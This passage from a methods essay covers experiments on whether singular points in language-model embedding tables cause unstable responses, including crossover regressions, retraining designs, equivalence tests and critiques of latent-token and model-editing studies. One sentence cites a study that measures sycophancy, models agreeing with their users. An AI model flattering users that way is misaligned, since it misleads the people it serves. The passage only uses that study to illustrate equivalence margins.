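Run A may be less stable in general, which would add the same amount to both differences. Half the gap between the differences, (0.016 + 0.004)/2 = 0.010, is the part that changes with the flag. Their average, 0.006, is the general difference between the runs.

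With many tokens and runs, the same calculation becomes a regression:

J(v, m) = a(v) + b(m) + β S(v, m) + error.

Here S(v, m) is the singularity score of token v in run m, or 1 for a flagged token and 0 for an unflagged one. The constant a(v) absorbs everything about token v that stays the same across runs, and b(m) absorbs the general level of stability of run m. The token-by-model interaction is the part of a token's score in one run that neither the token's average over runs nor the run's average over tokens explains. The coefficient β shows whether J varies with this interaction. In the example, β is 0.010.

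The design needs scores that truly differ between runs. If the geometry is much the same everywhere, the constants a(v) absorb most of it, and the remaining variation is largely measurement error. In the earlier notation, the expected estimate of β is its true value multiplied by

(ρ − r) / (1 − r).

With ρ = 0.8 and r = 0.6, this factor is 0.5, so the effect appears at half its true size. The factor reaches zero when the two correlations are equal. The crossover therefore works best under the fingerprint reading and is useless if the lists are noise. Using the continuous score also helps, as does requiring that a token flagged in one run be far from the threshold in the other.

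#### Swapping the maps

The ordinary p-value for β wrongly treats token-run pairs as independent. A better test pairs each run's behaviour with another run's singularity scores and estimates β again. If the link is specific to each run's geometry, a run's own scores should predict its behaviour better than another run's scores do. The p-value is the share of all possible pairings whose β is at least as large as the real one. Ten runs allow 3,628,800 pairings, but three allow only six, which makes the smallest possible p-value 0.17. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least four runs.

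#### What the crossover cannot exclude

Changing the seed changes the geometric score, but also the length and direction of the token's own row and the network that processes it. Each run may also learn different things about the word, even though its meaning in English stays the same. If run A learned "chairman" badly, that could cause both an odd row and unstable responses. The researcher can add the row length, the under-training score and the probability the run gives the word in each prompt to the regression, but can't adjust for differences that weren't measured.

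The order of the training text could also be a common cause. Most uses of a rare word might come late in run A and early in run B, which could affect both the row and the responses. Van der Wal and colleagues released the shuffled data for each seed, so a researcher can count how often each word appeared in, say, the last tenth of training and include that count too.

A clear crossover would show that the flag tracks something specific to the run, such as a steep response around that token. This would be a substantial finding, because word frequency and number of senses could not then be the whole explanation. It still would not show that the flag affects the output, because the Pythia models are untied and the argument from absent neighbours still applies to them.

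### Changing training on purpose

A researcher can test the common-cause claim by changing the suspected cause and retraining the model, with several seeds for each version. The designs below for tying, row length and frequency are proposals.

#### Tied and untied tables

In Quemy's sample, only the three models with tied embeddings lack a tail of very short rows. Quemy's hypothesis about rarely updated rows is based on this pattern. But those models also differ from the others in size, data and developer, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of tying. The direct test is to train the same architecture on the same data with and without tied embeddings, then compare the row lengths, the flags and J.

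Untying the input and output embeddings adds a second table, which has about 39 million weights in a model with GPT-2's vocabulary and 768 dimensions. The researcher should therefore also train a tied model with a similar total number of weights. Even if both the flags and J change, the change in J may come from output scoring rather than the geometry.

#### Rows of equal length

Quemy rescaled the table after training, only to measure it. A training experiment would instead reset every row to the same length after each update, so that no hub of short rows could form and the network could adapt to the constraint from the start.

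Fixing the lengths itself restricts training, so comparing against an ordinary model is not enough. A second version should also fix the lengths, but with each token's length drawn at random from those in an ordinary trained table. Both versions then restrict training in the same way, but only the second has short rows. If short rows make responses less stable, J should be higher in the second version, mainly for tokens with short rows. If J rises just as much for tokens with ordinary rows, the surrounding geometry during training is a more likely cause.

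#### Frequency without a change of meaning

Rare and common words differ in meaning as well as frequency, which makes the effect of frequency hard to isolate. One solution is to give a word two vocabulary entries and randomly assign 99% of its occurrences to one and 1% to the other. Both entries then have the same meaning and occur in the same kinds of sentence. If rarity causes both flagging and high J, the rare entry should be flagged more often and have a higher J. Their shared contexts may also place the two entries close together in the table, which would affect the neighbour counts. Splitting words evenly between two entries would show how much of the change comes from having a second entry at all.

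*Word sense extension* (2023) is a technical precedent. The researchers split ambiguous words by sense in five different ways. Each split created 15,198 new tokens, each with its own row in the embedding table, and the researchers trained a BERT-type model from scratch for each split. The same procedure would change word frequency if the words were split at random and would reduce polysemy if they were split by sense.

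#### Pseudowords

The opposite change merges two unrelated words into one, which creates artificial polysemy. Researchers have long used these merged words, called pseudowords, to test programs that tell word senses apart. One advantage, according to *Similarity-Based Models of Word Cooccurrence Probabilities*, is that researchers can choose two words with the same frequency and part of speech.

Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, ran this kind of experiment on language models. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on recipes and simple children's stories, using 50 versions of the text and three runs for each. In some versions they merged up to 50 pairs of very different words, such as "structure" and "marmelade", which became "structalade". In others they merged similar words, such as "mango" and "papaya", which became "papango". They replaced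 either all occurrences of the original words or half of them.

When the pseudowords replaced all occurrences, the models predicted the text as a whole slightly better, which Regneri and colleagues attribute to a smaller vocabulary relative to the length of the text. But accuracy was lower in batches that contained merged dissimilar words than in batches without pseudowords, while it was higher in batches with merged similar words and full replacement. This suggests that ambiguity makes a word harder to learn, although batches about "structure" and "marmelade" may have been harder even before the words were merged. Comparing the results with those for the same batches in the unmodified text would help to settle this.

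Regneri and colleagues found no difference in the entropy or spread of the input embeddings. But their experiment could hardly have found a singular point at a pseudoword, because they kept GPT-2's standard tokenizer, which splits "structalade" into several fragments. The pseudoword therefore had no row of its own in the embedding matrix where two meanings could meet, so the result is little evidence against the idea that polysemy produces singular points.

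Their check with Word2Vec, an older method that gives each whole word one vector, gives the idea more support. In the recipes, the average distance among a word's 20 nearest neighbours was 0.21 for words with one meaning, 0.28 for natural homonyms and 0.36 for merged dissimilar words. Merging words with different meanings does seem to scatter the neighbours. But merged similar words also reached 0.29, and scattered neighbours don't establish that a word sits at a singular point.

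A version designed for this question would add every pseudoword to the vocabulary as a single token. For each seed, the researcher would merge a random half of the chosen pairs and leave the rest separate, so that each pair serves as its own control across runs. Merging words with similar meanings would show the effect of merging without a large change in meaning. A merged word is as common as the two original words combined, so it also needs a comparison word with the same total frequency.

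The prompts should make the intended sense obvious, as in "She spread the structalade on her toast", because otherwise the two wordings could favour different senses. If merging produces more flags and also raises J, polysemy is a common cause of both. The researcher can then test whether merged words with higher singularity scores are less stable than other merged words. If they aren't, the flag adds no information beyond the fact that the word is ambiguous.

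Such experiments are affordable at small scale. Regneri and colleagues needed about 75 hours on one graphics processor for all their training runs.

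## Deciding whether the results show a causal link

Matching, smoothing, patching and retraining test different claims, so a positive result in one doesn't establish the claims the others test. The table lists the conclusion for each pattern of results a researcher is most likely to see. J is again the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between the responses to two wordings.

| Pattern | Verdict |
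|---|---|
| Flagged tokens have a higher J than random tokens, but not than matched tokens | The matched properties explain the difference |
| Smoothing lowers J no more than a random displacement of equal size | Moving the vector helps, but losing the flag does not |
| Smoothing lowers J more than those displacements | The new position is steadier, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the flag |
| Neighbour edits have an effect in tied models only | Neighbours act through output scoring |
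| Local sensitivity is higher at singular tokens, but neighbour edits change nothing | The flag marks steep places without causing the steepness |
| Across seeds, the instability follows the flag from word to word | The flag tracks something specific to each run, so frequency and word senses are not the whole explanation |
| Only a change in training alters J | The cause lies in training, and editing the finished table is no repair |
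| Neighbour edits change J in an untied model | The code is wrong, or a prompt contains a moved neighbour |
| No difference, with a wide confidence interval | Undecided |
| No difference, with a narrow interval and a successful positive control | Any effect is smaller than the chosen margin |

The first pattern requires the difference itself to shrink. Suppose flagged tokens exceed random tokens by 0.008 (95% interval 0.005 to 0.011) and matched tokens by 0.006 (95% interval −0.001 to 0.013). The difference from matched tokens is not significant, mainly because its interval is wider, and most of the original difference may remain.

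For the fourth pattern, editing the reading and scoring copies of GPT-2's table separately is better evidence than comparing GPT-2 with untied models.

In *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026), an intervention did no better than a random one. The paper studies models that generate internal vectors before answering questions about images. The experiment used questions that the models got wrong when those vectors were removed. Forcing the models' attention into the pattern it had while generating the vectors recovered 36% to 47% of the answers. But concentrating attention equally strongly on random parts of the image worked about as well, so there is no reliable evidence that it mattered where the attention was focused.

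### Results that would support or refute each claim

| Claim | Strongest realistic support | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity acts directly on the output | None in an untied model | Neighbour edits remove the flag and leave J the same |
| Neighbours act through output scoring | In several tied models, removing the flag in the scoring copy changes J more than sideways moves of equal length | Any change in J is smaller than the margin |
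| Singularity marks a steep response | Flagged tokens are more sensitive than matched tokens in ten seeds, and the sensitivity follows the flag | With reliable flags, the difference in sensitivity is smaller than the margin |
| Training causes both | Randomly making some vocabulary entries rare produces more flags and a higher J | The change in frequency alters neither, or only one of them |
| Geometry during training shapes the network | Keeping the geometry regular throughout training lowers J more than an equally strict constraint that leaves it irregular | The flags disappear, but J stays the same |

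The refutation of the common-cause claim covers only the cause that the researcher changed. If frequency has no effect, polysemy still might.

The last claim is the only one under which singular points could have a causal effect in an untied model. It is also the hardest to support, because constraining the embedding table changes other things about training. The result would be stronger if several different constraints each lowered J in proportion to the number of flags it removed.

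### How to support a null result

Robinson and colleagues predict less stable responses but don't say how much less, so the researcher has to choose the smallest effect of interest before seeing any results. If regular tokens have an average J of 0.040, that effect could be a difference of 0.002, or 5%.

An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a difference of 0.002 or more in either direction. The standard version uses two one-sided tests, one for each direction. Both are significant at the 5% level exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.002 and 0.002. For example, an interval from −0.001 to 0.0015 supports a null result, while one from −0.001 to 0.006 is inconclusive. Neither result would be significant in an ordinary significance test.

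Small experiments rarely pass an equivalence test, even when there is no effect. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) re-examines a comparison of two training methods, each run twice, whose average scores were within 0.006 of each other. The comparison failed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 (p = 0.33). In a simulation with the same variation between runs, this design passed only about 3% of the time. Even if the methods were identical, each would need twelve runs for an 80% chance of passing.

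The design for singular tokens needs fewer runs because each run contains both flagged and matched tokens. If the true difference is zero, ten runs give about an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test with a margin equal to the standard deviation between runs.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) shows how a margin set in advance separates a null result from an unresolved one. It examines a test of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, with a margin of 4.5 percentage points. One comparison, based on 196 questions, passed with a p-value of 0.0415. Another had fewer questions and could only bound the effect at 15.2 points, so the paper classes it as unresolved.

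An equivalence margin chosen after seeing the results can bound the effect but can't prove equivalence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each result would pass, and treats it only as a bound. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) also reports such bounds, partly because even a trivial effect would be statistically significant in its sample of more than 11,000 paired trials. Readers can judge whether an effect as large as the bound would matter, but researchers shouldn't present the bound as a test that the result passed.

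A null result also needs a positive control, which is a known effect that the method should detect. A planted effect is a better control than under-trained tokens because it can be made as small as the margin. Some under-trained tokens behave so erratically that detecting them doesn't show the method can find a small effect. To plant one, the researcher rotates the vectors of some regular tokens in only one of the two wordings, choosing an angle that raises J by 0.002 on a separate set of prompts. The experiment should then find a rise of about 0.002 on its own prompts.

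This control tests the measurement but not whether the flagged points are truly singular. False flags dilute an effect, so a difference of 0.010 at true singular points could average only 0.0015 over the list, which is inside the margin. A null result would then be correct for the list as a whole, even though true singular points do have an effect.

### The null result for latent visual tokens

Some models that answer questions about images first generate latent tokens, which are internal vectors that the model feeds back to itself as input without turning them into words. The models' developers intended these tokens as a kind of visual imagination. In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answers depend on them.

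Researchers replaced every latent token in every question with the same vector in a model called Monet. They tried several replacements in Mirage, a model trained for specific tasks. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and Mirage's results are from its second training stage.

| Test | Original | After replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Monet, visual search | 82.7 | 83.3 |
| Monet, HR-Bench-4K | 71.1 | 70.1 |
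| Monet, MME-RealWorld-Lite | 46.9 | 46.2 |
| Mirage, random noise | 77.0 | 76.2 |
| Mirage, values close to zero | 77.0 | 35.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that latent tokens have little influence on the answers. They attribute the one large drop to an intervention so strong that the model began to repeat itself.

They report no margin, confidence intervals or equivalence test, and the benchmarks are small. The visual search benchmark, introduced in *V* (2023), has 191 questions, so the rise from 82.7% to 83.3% is a net gain of one correct answer. Many more answers could have changed in both directions and cancelled out. If ten answers went from wrong to right and nine from right to wrong, the 90% interval for the change in accuracy would run from about −3.2 to +4.3 percentage points. The results would then count as equivalent with a margin of 5 points, but not with a margin of 2.

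HR-Bench-4K has 800 items, but they come from only 200 images. According to *Self-Prophetic Decoding to Unlock Visual Search in LVLMs* (2026), its makers created the other 600 items by rotating the answer options. Treating the 800 items as independent would make the interval too narrow.

Like top-1 agreement, accuracy misses changes in confidence that leave the answer the same. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) instead measures how the log-probability of the correct answer changes when one latent token is replaced.

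Li and colleagues compare Monet with a model they trained to describe its visual reasoning in text. When another model rewrote that text to lead to a wrong answer, accuracy on the visual search benchmark fell from 85.9% to 22.5%. The replacements for Monet's latent tokens were merely uninformative, so a fair positive control would have replaced the text with something equally uninformative.

A follow-up, *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern in four models, including Monet, and added the missing control. The control was a model trained on puzzles with rotated shapes, in which the latent tokens contained information that was hard to get from the image. Its accuracy was 86% with the correct latent tokens and 26% with random noise, about the same as guessing, so replacing latent tokens does reveal dependence when it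 exists.

Their statistics still don't establish equivalence. For each model, they found at least one replacement that didn't do significantly worse than the model's own latent tokens, which is again a failure to find a difference. At least one replacement also always kept accuracy within 2 points of the original, but picking the best of several noisy results makes a small loss easier to miss.

The conclusion also depends on which null hypothesis the evidence supports. *CALR* (2026) tested a different latent reasoner. Removing its latent tokens or replacing them with random values cut accuracy from 0.43 to 0.01, while replacing them with a constant or with tokens from another question left accuracy at 0.43 and 0.42, respectively. That model needs something in those positions, but not content specific to the question. Mirage's collapse with near-zero values may have a similar explanation.

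The study and its follow-up make it unlikely that the content of latent tokens plays a large role in the models tested. The study doesn't rule out a loss of a few points, and it doesn't cover latent reasoning in general, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026), for example, removing early latent vectors harmed performance.

### Why finding the location does not settle the edit

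In the invented patching example, most of the information about "donor" left the slot between layers 3 and 6. Research on how models store facts suggests that this doesn't make those layers the right place for a repair.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that the open model GPT-J can reproduce. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of patching that adds noise to the subject of the prompt and then restores the original states in a few layers at a time. They also edited the weights of one layer to make the model give a false answer, such as saying that a university in Madrid is in Sweden.

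At layer 6, the usual layer for this editing method, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13. It would have been positive if facts were easiest to edit where tracing located them. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits at layer 6 had an average success score of 99%, which left little variation to predict. But results were similar for the other editing methods and goals, with tracing explaining at most an additional 3.2% of the variation.

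Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up a fact over many layers, so an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing shows where information passes through the model, which may not be where an edit works best.

In later work, the mismatch between tracing and editing varied between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods in two models that generate text by filling in masked words, and found a correlation across layers of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. Tracing can also place the same fact at different layers depending on how the prompt is worded. In an example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20.

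A successful edit is poor evidence that a behaviour is located where the edit was made. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With a simple edit, the heads that seemed to encode truthfulness worked much better than random ones. When they optimised the edit for each set of heads, random heads often worked just as well. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five of these edits were as effective as fine-tuning the whole model.

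The strongest evidence that location can matter comes from models in which researchers chose which weights would store particular information. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) trained models on the details of invented people. Training on each group of people could change only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Existing methods for removing information were bad at finding those weights, and the details could often be recovered afterwards. A simple method that was given the correct weights removed the details well and made them hard to recover.

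This is compatible with Hase and colleagues' results. They compared edits with the route information takes through the layers, whereas Boglioni and colleagues knew which weights stored the information. Erasing information permanently may also require more precision than overriding an answer. But ordinary training doesn't confine information to a separate set of weights, so the benefit may be smaller in ordinary models.

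For "donor", the researcher should compare repairs in layers 3 to 6 with repairs in other layers and in the embedding row, optimising each equally. If a repair in layer 10 works best, that is a good reason to use it, but not evidence that the instability began there.

### From raw effects to a verdict

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher runs the geometric test on ten untied models that differ only in their seed. The researcher sets the margin in advance at 0.002 for every comparison of J. All values in the table are in thousandths, so the margin is 2 in the table's units.

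| Run | J of flagged minus random tokens | J of flagged minus matched tokens | Fall in J after smoothing | Fall in J after control rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 15 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 13 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 16 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Mean | 12.0 | 7.0 | 3.8 | 3.4 |

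Matching reduces the difference from 12.0 to 7.0, so the matched properties account for about 42% of the original difference. The ten matched differences have a standard deviation of 2.58, which gives a standard error of 2.58/√10 = 0.82. The 95% interval is 7.0 ± 2.26 × 0.82, or 5.2 to 8.8. The whole interval lies above the margin, so the remaining difference is large enough to matter.

Smoothing lowers J by 3.8, but subtracting the effect of the control rotations leaves an average reduction of 0.4, with a 90% interval from 0.0 to 0.8, well inside the margin. Even if half the flagged tokens were false positives and smoothing affected them no more than the control rotations did, the upper limit for the others would be about 1.6. The positive control also works, with a planted rise of 2.0 measured as 1.9.

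Three runs would not have been enough, because with only the first three, the 90% interval for the same comparison is −1.6 to 2.3, which extends beyond the margin.

The remaining tests look for the source of the difference:

- Moving the neighbours removes the flags but changes J only by rounding error.
- Local sensitivity is 1.8 times as high at flagged tokens as at matched ones, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 2.3.
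- In the crossover analysis, each run's own singularity scores predict its J better than those of another run do, with a p-value of 0.003.

The flag marks places where these models respond steeply, but it does not cause the instability. The crossover result rules out word frequency and number of senses as the whole explanation, but it does not rule out differences in how well each model learned a word. People could use the flags to choose steadier wordings, but smoothing has no advantage over other moves of the same size.

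### Checklist for reviewing an experiment

- Which kind of stability does the claim concern, and are the models tied or untied?
- Are there more flags than chance would produce, and do they survive removal of the short rows?
- Did the researchers fix the token list, main outcome and margin before measuring behaviour?
- Do the control tokens match in frequency, row length, number of senses and type?
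- Did every edit have a control of equal size, and did the researchers rerun the geometric test afterwards?
- Do neighbour edits leave the output of an untied model the same?
- Does the sample size count training runs, tokens or just prompts?
- Does a null result come with a confidence interval inside the margin and a positive control of similar size?
- If the researchers recommend a repair, did they compare it with equally optimised repairs elsewhere?
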